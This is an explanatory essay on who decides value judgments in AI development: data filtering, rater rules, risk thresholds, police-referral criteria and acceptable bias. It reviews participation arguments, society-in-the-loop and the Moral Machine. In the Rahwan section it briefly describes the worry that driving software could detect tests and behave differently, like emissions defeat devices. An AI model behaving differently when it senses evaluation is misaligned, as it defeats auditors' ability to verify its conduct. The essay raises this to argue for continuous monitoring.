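# Participation in AI development: who decides on data, risk thresholds and acceptable bias

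## Which choices in building an AI system are value judgments, and who makes them now?

Participation in AI development means that people outside the team building an AI system contribute to decisions about it. They may be users, employees of a company that buys the system, residents of a town or a sample of the general public. Their contribution may range from answering a survey to vetoing a decision. This kind of participation is older than AI, but research on it in AI is fairly recent. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 56 publications.

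Some decisions in building an AI system are value judgments, which measurement cannot settle. An engineer can measure how often a filter throws out harmless web pages, or how often a chatbot gives wrong advice about medicines, but not how many such errors are too many. Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about that, because they give different weight to the things at stake. The company that builds the system currently makes most of these judgments.

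That company is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI model or system. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system on or for other people, such as a bank that runs its customer service on a model it has licensed. A company that builds a chatbot and also offers it to the public is both. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "deploying" in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) to mean making a system available, whereas under the EU's AI Act a deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. The EU's definition is more useful for asking who decides, because it separates the maker of a chatbot from the hospital or bank that uses it.

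### A chatbot from plan to monitoring

The OECD divides the life of an AI system into planning and design, data collection and processing, model building, testing, release, operation and monitoring, and retirement. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, by Jauhar, Parthasarathy and colleagues, divides it more coarsely into design, development and deployment, followed by continuous monitoring. In both schemes the stages overlap and repeat. For example, a developer that finds a fault in testing may go back to the data. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT goes through all of these stages.

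The first choice in planning an AI system is what it is for. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT on X without telling his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published the same month, introduced a group of outside researchers who would advise the company and pose questions. These advisers unanimously opposed the adult mode. Part of the dispute was factual. OpenAI's age-detection system mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. If that rate held across the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week, about 12 million could get through. But deciding whether the feature is worth having, or what error rate would be tolerable, also requires a value judgment.

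The council is an example of consultation, in which people give their views and someone else decides. Its unanimous vote did not end the plan, and OpenAI kept saying that the adult mode would come. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the company shelved it indefinitely in late March 2026 after pushback from staff, investors and advisers. How much the advisers contributed to that outcome is unclear.

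Developers also decide what data to use. A chatbot learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and the developer must choose which pages to leave out. A word filter strict enough to catch most pornography will also remove some sex education, and perhaps posts by people describing abuse they have suffered. Engineers can estimate how much pornography a filter misses and how much other material it wrongly removes, but choosing between these errors is a value judgment. The developer's data staff usually make it, or a supplier does if the developer buys a finished dataset. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that data are objects of design just as much as the system that learns from them.

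During training, the developer pays workers to write example answers or compare the chatbot's answers, then adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Written instructions define what counts as preferable. In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's instructions, in a report that Dawn carried as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The rules, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. The rules banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, so a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people was acceptable. They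 also allowed romantic conversation with children.

After Reuters asked about the passages on children, Meta called them erroneous and deleted them. It did not comment on the race example and declined to share the revised document. The episode shows how much a rule for raters can differ from a technical specification. Somebody at Meta decided how to balance a user's freedom to ask for an ugly argument with the standing of the people it insults. The contractors who applied the rule had no evident part in setting it, and the public learned of it only through Reuters.

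Testing an AI system involves choosing which harms to look for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company handles severe risks, lists four: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing before it. The company drew up the list itself, with outside feedback "where appropriate".

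A threshold of 50 deaths does not cover most of the ways a chatbot can serve some people worse than others, so a developer has to look for those separately, if it looks at all. Suppose tests showed that a chatbot gave wrong advice about medicine doses twice as often in Tamil as in English. The developer could delay the release and pay for better Tamil data. It could switch off medical answers in Tamil, though that would also treat Tamil speakers worse. Or it could accept the gap and publish it. In practice, "acceptable bias" means a gap that those in charge decide to tolerate. The developer makes that decision first, and a hospital that offers the chatbot to Tamil-speaking patients makes it again.

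Before releasing a model, a developer decides how much risk to accept. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into tiers. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI uses evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a tier, but calls the decision a "holistic judgment". Staff then estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and the company does not deploy the model if that risk exceeds "acceptable levels". OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy Californian and European rules, so some of this is now legally required, but the company still defines the tiers and decides what risk is acceptable.

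A four-person panel at OpenAI, led by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, has the authority to halt the release of systems it finds unsafe, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2025). This is binding power, meaning the authority to make or veto a decision that the developer or deployer must follow. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. These views are compatible because a decision can be good even if someone else should have made it.

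After release, companies that monitor how people use a chatbot must decide when to report a user to the police, which few people would think of as part of building one. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account that its automated system had flagged and human reviewers had examined. Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian police, but OpenAI concluded that the posts did not meet its threshold of "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The user later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

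So a different threshold would lead to a different decision about the same posts. Experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped OpenAI refine the criteria, and their knowledge of warning signs is evidence. But deciding how many harmless users to report to the police in order to catch one dangerous one is a judgment about privacy and safety. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a legal analysis of the case, finds that OpenAI's failure to report did not breach Canadian law, so the company was free to make that judgment alone. The Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC objects that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no public accountability when they get it wrong.

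### Who has a stake

The police threshold concerned the safety of people who may never have used ChatGPT. Affected people are those who bear a system's consequences, whether or not they use it. A stakeholder is a person or group whose rights or interests an AI system affects or could affect. The OECD sometimes uses a wider definition that includes everyone involved in AI systems, which would include investors and the developer itself.

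For a chatbot, it helps to distinguish four groups. Users know whether the answers help them. Affected non-users include job applicants whose letters an employer runs through the chatbot, writers whose books went into the training data, and people living near the data centre. Workers who label data know the rating instructions from applying them, and some spend their days on graphic material. Members of the general public may have no particular stake in a given feature, but as citizens they have a claim to a say in rules that apply to everyone.

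The interests of users and potential victims can conflict. On police referrals, users could lose privacy but potential victims could lose far more, so a survey of users alone would mainly represent one side. Young (2025), a researcher on technology governance, warns in *Participatory AI?* that a random sample of the public can dilute the concerns of the people most exposed to a system with the opinions of those who have little at stake. She would begin with the people most likely to be harmed. She concedes that this group does not represent everyone, but she expects it to produce specific changes that developers can act on, whereas large public forums often yield abstract opinions. She also admits that close work with communities is hard to apply to commercial AI, which reaches countless communities at once. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since a developer has reason to draw a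 random sample when seeking a fair mandate for a general rule, and to consult the people a product hurts when trying to find out how it hurts them.

Data workers tend to be overlooked altogether. More than 49,000 workers in 167 countries filtered and checked the pictures for ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million images that became a standard test for computer vision. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) point out in *Power to the People?* that publications often fail to mention such contributors, and that the usual protections for research participants often do not cover them. Birhane and colleagues are also sceptical of counting people as participants just because a company has harvested their social media posts, since in their view people must know they are participating.

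Choosing whom to invite is therefore also a value judgment, usually made before participation starts. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners and found that project owners nearly always decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each one played and whether the group had to agree. Some projects used stand-ins for stakeholders. One team designing an educational system asked teachers to think like children. In another project, a participant trained a model of their own preferences, which would vote on their behalf for an unspecified time, even if they changed their mind.

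### Where the practice comes from

Participatory design grew out of projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran together in the late 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace them or make their jobs less skilled. The unions wanted influence over both the technology and the work itself. According to Birhane and colleagues, American corporations took up the method in the same period because involving office workers made for better products at lower cost, whether or not the workers benefited. Participatory research has separate roots in urban planning, education and social work, and aims to give the people most directly affected by a policy more say in decisions. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder", a scale of how much power participants have, also came from planning. Similar methods spread through international development and health care. The citizens' assembly came from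 political philosophy. It is a group of people, usually drawn by lot, who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. A company that says it has made its AI participatory may have any of these methods in mind.

### When people take part, and whether their view binds

The meaning of a claim that people participated in AI development depends on the stage at which they took part and whether anyone had to do what they said. A process can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

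The OECD asks companies to let stakeholders give input before major decisions that may affect them, and it lists opportunities for this at stages ranging from internal discussions about a product's purpose to evaluation after release. But in practice, most participatory efforts in AI come after developers have fixed the core of the system, according to Elmqvist and colleagues. Public-sector interviewees told Delgado and colleagues of cases in which legislation had already mandated an AI tool for assessing risk, so stakeholders could discuss how to use it but no longer whether to use it.

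OpenAI's two bodies differ in when they act and how much power they have. The well-being council gave its view on the adult mode before launch, when OpenAI could still easily drop the idea, but it could only advise. Kolter's panel can stop a finished model, but by then OpenAI has already settled the data and the rating instructions, and the panel is itself part of OpenAI. Early advice may well change more than a late veto, if the developer chooses to listen.

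Outsiders hold binding power in other fields. Jauhar and colleagues describe India's 2013 land acquisition law. Before taking land, the authorities must prepare a social impact study together with the affected families and discuss it in public. If the land is for a private company, 80 percent of those families must also consent, so they can block the acquisition. For decisions about its models, by contrast, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts and other stakeholders.

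## Why should developers not make these choices alone?

The four main arguments for sharing these choices with outsiders concern the harm that errors cause, the people who suffer it, fairness between people who disagree about values, and knowledge that developers lack. The arguments differ in how much power they support giving outsiders, and critics have replies to all of them. Much of the debate uses the slogan "democratising AI", which covers several aims that can conflict.

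### What "democratising AI" can mean

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four things that AI companies mean by the phrase. Democratising use means making AI easy for many people to use, as Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, aimed to do. Democratising development means helping more people to build AI. For example, over 1,000 volunteers, coordinated by the startup Hugging Face and funded by the French government, built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing the money AI makes more widely, for instance through taxes or a "windfall clause", a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they reach a sizeable share of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over how AI is developed, used and shared.

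These aims can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find new poisons. If the public had a say, it might well choose to restrict the tool, and then democratic governance would reduce access. Seger and colleagues give governance precedence because, they argue, wide access is good only if the people it affects want it. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues make a similar point in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, using the example of a 1950s toy, an atomic energy kit that let American children handle real uranium. Anyone could buy the kit, but that did not give the public control over nuclear technology.

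The order of decisions also matters, because a vote cannot recall a model's files once they are public. In early 2023 Meta gave only approved researchers access to the files of its language model LLaMA, but they leaked to the public about a week later.

### How bad each error would be

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot keep values out of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough to accept one, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had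 ever asked themselves that question.

Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) used studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that this risk affects the internal stages of research as well as the choice of topic and the use of results. In AI testing, those stages would include deciding whether a chatbot's ambiguous answer counts as dangerous and drawing conclusions from scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to target help better, while the opposite error may lead governments to waste money on algorithms that fail the people they should help.

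A simple formula shows where the value judgment lies. Let p be the probability that a model is hazardous. Holding back a safe model costs c_false alarm, and releasing a hazardous one costs c_miss. The expected cost of holding the model back is therefore (1 − p) × c_false alarm, and the expected cost of releasing it is p × c_miss. Holding it back is the better choice when releasing it has the higher expected cost, which gives the rule:

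**act if p > c_false alarm / (c_false alarm + c_miss)**

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should delay release whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. Suppose testers estimate a 5 percent chance that a new model is hazardous. A company that uses a ratio of 9 would release it and one that uses 99 would not, even though both accept that estimate. Estimating the chance of a hazard is a technical task, but no test can show whether the ratio should be 9 or 99.

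*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same rule outside AI, for approving manufacturing processes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to red-teaming, the deliberate probing of an AI system for harmful behaviour, and calculates how many tests are needed depending on how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If an unsafe model would misbehave once in 100 attempts, the regulator needs at least 915 tests that find no misbehaviour. If it would misbehave once in 10,000 attempts, the number rises to 92,097, which is beyond current practice. Choosing a testing budget therefore also involves a value judgment. A company that stops at 1,000 tests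 accepts weaker evidence about rare failures, whether or not anyone there chose to do so deliberately.

One objection is that testers could report the 5 percent and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, so the same problem arises. Some critics found this unconvincing. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts their criticism but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, for practical reasons including the form in which they have to communicate results.

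Developers gain little from the objection even if it succeeds. If testers can report a bare probability, someone outside the company can judge how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If they cannot, the tests already contain value judgments, and outsiders have reason to examine those too. But the argument does not show who the outsiders should be. Rudner, who did not propose a vote, wanted scientists to become aware of their value judgments and state them precisely, and he hoped for a science of ethics to guide them.

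### Who bears the consequences

The formula adds up losses without regard to who bears them. If a company delays a model, it loses revenue and its users wait longer for a useful product, but if it misses a hazard, the people harmed may never have used the model. According to the all-affected principle, people affected by a decision should have a say in it.

The principle needs to specify which effects count, because taken literally it covers far too much. A baker who cuts prices affects the baker across the street, who still has no claim to a vote on them. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) base their version on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of domination, in which some people can determine what others do, or the conditions under which they act, while the others have no such power over them. They argue that search engines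 and social media feeds now shape the lives of millions of people in this way. Their examples also include Dutch municipalities, where civil servants developed algorithms at their own discretion, without a policy decision by elected politicians. On this view, the lack of reciprocal control is wrong in itself, even when the algorithm works well.

Wielinga and Buijsman also cite evidence that people care about being heard. In a study by Lee and colleagues (2019), an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. The members did not think it fairer after its rules were explained to them, but they did after they were allowed to discuss and change the division, even though 80 percent of the groups left it as it was. This may show that people value having a voice, but as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, it may also show that the participants had satisfied themselves that the division was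 already good. Because the study measured how fair the process seemed, its findings do little to guard against participation washing, in which a company claims credit for listening without giving anyone influence.

Even under the narrower version, a general-purpose chatbot affects very many people. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, accept that involving everyone is impractical and propose involving representatives of the affected groups. They expect this to be easier for a medical system than for one used throughout public administration, and hardest for a product like ChatGPT. The groups will also want different things. A patient whom a new model could help has an interest in early release, while a possible victim of its misuse has an interest in delay. The all-affected principle gives both a right to be heard but does not specify how much weight each should get.

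### Fairness between people who disagree

The legitimacy argument starts from this kind of conflict. Aligning an AI system means making it act according to chosen values. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical problem of getting a system to follow given rules from the normative problem of choosing the rules. They quote the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who warn that aligning AI with one moral scheme "may lead to unjust value imposition or even domination". In earlier work, Gabriel argued that AI has become part of the background structure of society. Political philosophers have long held that such structures must be justifiable to the people who live under them.

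Reasonable people disagree about moral questions, and nobody can prove their own answer correct. So a company that builds its answer into a widely used product cannot justify it to people who disagree just by saying it is true. Steingrüber and Baum call this a "justificatory gap". A fair procedure might fill it by giving those people a reason to accept the result anyway. Seger and colleagues similarly describe the goal as getting people to accept that the process was fair and well considered, even if they disagree with the decision.

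Steingrüber and Baum are sympathetic to this argument but find it incomplete. They think it is most promising as an argument about coercion, and ask whether a chatbot's rules coerce anyone. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can switch to another assistant or go to the butcher. The assistant becomes coercive only if it is more or less the only way to shop. A market with many differently aligned assistants could therefore solve the problem without a vote.

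This argument is a philosophical version of a common defence of developers, that anyone who dislikes a product can choose another. The defence works reasonably well for users, but not for a job applicant whose prospective employer chose the screening software, or for the victim of a crime that a chatbot helped someone commit. It also requires products that differ, so Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that all follow much the same values.

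Democratic procedures rest on assumptions that some people may reject, such as the equal weight of every vote. Whatever everyone can agree on may also be too limited to guide an AI system. Experts could instead use rules for acting under moral uncertainty. One rule, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", weights each moral theory by its plausibility, scores every option under each theory and picks the option with the highest weighted total. This might justify a decision without a vote, but people who disagree about morality will probably disagree about the weights too.

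### What affected people know

The last, more practical argument is that affected people know about harms that developers miss. In *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* (2023), Murphy and Taylor argue that local knowledge makes AI more effective and less harmful. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, used the same idea to defend democratising development by letting anyone download and modify Stable Diffusion. He argued that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam except the Vietnamese. This is also a reason for developers to ask Vietnamese users what goes wrong before they release a model.

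Whether inviting outsiders helps developers find errors is an empirical question. A Tamil-speaking pharmacist might notice that a chatbot confuses two local brands of medicine, which a tester who reads only translations could miss. Developers can also find such errors by releasing a system in stages and watching how people use it, but then they learn of a mistake only after someone has received the wrong advice. They also learn mostly about users, because the chat logs contain nothing from the people a user harms.

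A more ambitious version holds that large groups are better than experts at finding the right answer to moral questions. It usually relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. With a 40 percent chance each, the majority will be wrong just as often, so the argument requires voters who are more likely to be right than wrong. Their errors must also be independent, or at least not too closely connected, which is unlikely when they read the same news. Steingrüber and Baum add that a group of experts could hold a vote too. They also point out that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which fits poorly with the doubts about moral truth that motivate the legitimacy argument.

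### The case against wider participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the best-known critic, Himmelreich (2022), raises five objections to the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI.

- The call rests on weak grounds. Participation is expensive and slow and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain his view, that justification could come from coercion, from pervasive effects on people's lives or from involvement in a system of cooperation, but AI itself adds none of these. If a court uses an algorithm, the coercive power belongs to the court.
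- It is redundant, because legislatures, agencies and courts already govern AI along with everything else.
- It consumes resources that the most marginalised people lack, such as time, money and connections, so it can create new injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, and produces oversights and moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong remedy. Many calls to democratise AI respond to cases such as discriminatory hiring software, which more participation will not necessarily fix.

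Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This fits the common view that elected governments, not ad hoc panels, should decide such matters. Voters who can remove a government have no such power over a panel whose members and agenda a company has picked. Supporters of participation concede much of this. Birhane and colleagues write that participatory activities private companies convene cannot replace democratic politics, and that democratic institutions are better suited to settling some norms. Seger and colleagues note that volunteers have only a weak claim to speak for everyone else, and consider a representative group drawn by lot more legitimate.

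Himmelreich's critics have replied to most of his points. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that AI does coerce, in the sense that people in modern societies can no longer avoid it in medicine, finance or the courts. This stretches the word, as they partly admit, and it does not show that any particular developer coerces anyone. Wielinga and Buijsman give the stronger example of social networks, which could not exist in their present form without their algorithms, so it makes little sense to blame the institution but not the software.

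Wielinga and Buijsman respond to the redundancy objection by pointing out that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text does not mean that the public has agreed to let AI replace translators. Similarly, the rules behind OpenAI's safety framework leave the company to decide which risks are acceptable. Himmelreich could answer that legislatures should fill such gaps, and within one country that may be the best solution. It works less well for a chatbot used worldwide, because many of its users did not elect the government that regulates it.

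Better design can partly answer the cost objection. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and relying on other kinds of representation for people who are too ill to take part. They also prefer involving people in governance, which gives participants control, to involving them in design, where they may end up doing unpaid work for the company. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in public spaces, notes that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and proposes that spending on AI should rise with the risk. It accepts that organised interests can capture a participatory body. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) treats eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but also grants that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

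In an essay for Publix, Zimmermann describes a more direct defence of developers, the widespread belief that only large technology companies have the know-how, resources and speed to compete with undemocratic rivals. She replies that building good AI is a different goal from giving citizens control over it. On expertise, *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents have power over objectives and acceptable risks, while experts make the technical decisions within those limits. In the formula, experts would estimate the probability and residents would choose the cost ratio. The division is less clear in practice, because residents can hardly compare the harm of a delay with that of a hazard until an expert has described both.

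The need to act quickly is a good reason not to convene an assembly during an attack, but a weaker reason to stop outsiders from setting limits in advance if someone can foresee the danger.

Developers can also object that they are legally responsible for their products and a citizens' panel is not. But the law does not cover every bad decision, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed. A company can also fairly remain liable for what it releases if a panel can only veto releases, because a veto never forces it to sell something it thinks unsafe. The objection is much stronger against a panel that could order a release or dictate the details of a design.

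### Advice or a veto

The argument from inductive risk supports openness, and perhaps consultation. A company could satisfy it by publishing the ratio it uses and inviting comments. The knowledge argument also supports only consultation, since a developer can learn from a pharmacist's report without giving her a veto. If the developer habitually ignores such reports, that is a reason to force it to respond, but a regulator could do this just as well as a panel could.

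The all-affected principle can support giving people more than an advisory role. If the wrong is one-sided control, it remains when a company can ignore the advice it receives. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore want representation to be effective, with due weight given to what people say, though this does not amount to a veto. Maas and Moreno Inglés go further, holding that participation has value in itself only when stakeholders have real decision-making power, which would include the option to refuse a system altogether.

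Legitimacy also requires binding power, because a fair procedure cannot justify a decision if the company can still decide otherwise. But the participants need not hold that power themselves. It could belong to a legislature, a regulator, or an assembly chosen by lottery whose decisions are legally binding. Himmelreich would prefer a legislature or a regulator, and none of his objections is a reason to leave the choice to the developer.

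Steingrüber and Baum conclude that combining expert judgment with public input may work best, at least in some settings. For the model with a 5 percent chance of being hazardous, a public body might set the ratio at 99 and leave the testing to the company. The company would then have to withhold the model unless it revised its estimate to below 1 percent.

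## What does the society-in-the-loop framework propose?

Society-in-the-loop is a proposal that the people an algorithm affects negotiate the values it follows, and that someone monitor whether it follows them. A public body that decides how much worse a missed hazard is than a delay needs both, to find out what the public thinks and to check that companies comply. Iyad Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab, sketched the idea in a 2016 blog post and set it out fully in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), which appeared in print in 2018.

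### From one supervisor to a society

The name adapts an older engineering idea, the human-in-the-loop system, in which a machine does most of the work while a person watches and steps in when necessary, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Rahwan gives this person two jobs: catching mistakes and answering for the outcome. For example, a credit scoring system may turn down an adult as too young because someone mistyped her age, and a clerk who sees her photograph can correct the error. Someone must also answer for the outcome because nobody knows how to punish an algorithm, and a person who would suffer for its mistakes has a reason to prevent them.

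Both jobs depend on everyone agreeing about what counts as a mistake. Passengers, pilot and airline all want the plane to land safely. But suppose the software in millions of self-driving cars could make pedestrians safer only by putting passengers at more risk. A supervisor would find no error to correct, and would have no standing to decide whose safety comes first. Adding more experts would not help, because they would be settling a conflict between passengers and pedestrians who never asked them to.

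Rahwan summarizes the framework as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL means society-in-the-loop and HITL means human-in-the-loop. Someone still oversees the machine, but the people with a stake in it agree on the standard. They have to decide together how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens.

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that government is legitimate because of a social contract, in which people consent to a ruler who enforces their agreements with each other. Later thinkers added that the ruler must carry out the people's will and answer for violating their rights. Rahwan thinks algorithms that filter news or allocate work need similar consent because they now govern parts of people's lives, whether a state or a company runs them. He compares the public's role to that of citizens, who don't draft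 laws but can give feedback on them and replace the people who do the drafting. He does not expect the public to rule on individual cases.

### What Rahwan says it would take

Somebody first has to put values into a form that engineers can use. Rahwan writes that lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting moral hazards but cannot always state their expectations precisely enough for a designer to build them into a system. For example, "be fair to pedestrians" would have to become something a programmer can calculate, such as a maximum ratio of pedestrian to passenger injuries. To find out what people value, he suggests design methods that start from users' values, large online surveys, and software that measures how people on social media react when an AI system does something wrong.

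Negotiation requires a measure of how much each option harms people who had no part in the decision. Rahwan's example is the speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent road accidents but also rule out driving, so regulators look for a tolerable balance and adjust it as they learn. The software in a car involves far more settings than a speed limit, and a system that keeps learning can shift the balance after its makers have set it.

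Rahwan offers two ways to reach agreement. The first is computational social choice, which studies algorithms that combine many people's preferences, for instance by voting. The second uses a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold in society. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed programming self-driving cars to do what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. He expects people would pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. These methods differ more than Rahwan's paper suggests, because only voting requires people to take part. A philosopher can work out the Rawlsian answer alone, so a company could adopt it without consulting anybody.

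Rahwan would check compliance by observing what algorithms do more than by examining their source code, because discrimination often arises from how code and data interact. One researcher found that searching for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Professional auditors could similarly test a hiring algorithm by sending it invented applications. However, a system may detect such tests. Some cars contained "defeat devices" that let them pass emissions tests and still pollute on the road, and Rahwan warns that driving software might detect a suspicious number of ethical dilemmas and behave differently. He therefore wants continuous monitoring in real conditions, partly by other algorithms.

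Rahwan also considers the journalist Walter Lippmann's objection that the public cannot know enough to decide policy questions. He largely agrees about questions that require expertise, but replies that experts cannot dictate what a society should value, and that the public's values should set the standard for judging both experts and algorithms.

### The Moral Machine

Rahwan and his colleagues had already built the Moral Machine, a website for collecting such values. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one scenario, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Visitors choose an outcome in 13 such scenarios per session. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

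The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. The other strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Visitors had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

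The researchers compared answers from the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. In an Eastern cluster that included Japan and Indonesia, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere. In a Southern cluster that included Latin America, it was much stronger.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but that those who give children no special status should prepare to explain why and to face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. On this view, the Moral Machine is a loose form of consultation, since no carmaker or government had promised to consider the results.

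### Turning the answers into votes

Some of the same researchers also built a system that makes the choice itself, using 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a last resort for cases in which the car cannot avoid a collision and the law does not specify what to do.

The system represents each voter by a list of weights, one for each feature of a scenario. An option's score for that voter is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights:

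**score(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃**

The model assumes that people waver, so a higher score makes a choice more likely but not certain. Suppose Ana's weights are 0.4 for each adult spared and 0.7 for each child. Sparing two adults then scores 0.8 and sparing one child 0.7, and the model predicts that she would spare the adults 54 percent of the time. The computer finds the weights that best explain a person's actual choices.

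A car can't run 1.3 million models in time during an emergency, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance. If Ben gives an adult 0.4 and a child 1.0, his and Ana's weights average 0.4 for an adult and 0.85 for a child. The two adults still score 0.8, but the child now scores 0.85, so the car spares the child.

This shortcut agreed with a fuller vote among the individual models in 98.2 percent of test cases with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten, so averaging loses little information about the models. However, the researchers could not check on the real data whether the models describe the voters correctly. In a simulation with invented voters, 30 comparisons per person were enough to pick the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, but Moral Machine visitors had made only about 14 each.

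### A food charity lets its stakeholders vote

A project in Pittsburgh tried something similar with people who knew the problem first-hand. The charity 412 Food Rescue has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers, who might handle over 100 donations on a busy day, often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 percent of the organisations got 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help choose recipients, but sending food to the neediest places can mean longer drives, and someone had to decide how to balance need against distance.

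For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working on this with 23 donors, volunteers, charity staff and employees of recipient organisations. The factors the algorithm considered, such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation, came from earlier interviews with stakeholders. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, and a computer learned from these choices how much weight the participant gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, saw where these disagreed with the learned model, and chose whichever represented them better. Ten preferred the learned model and five their own rules.

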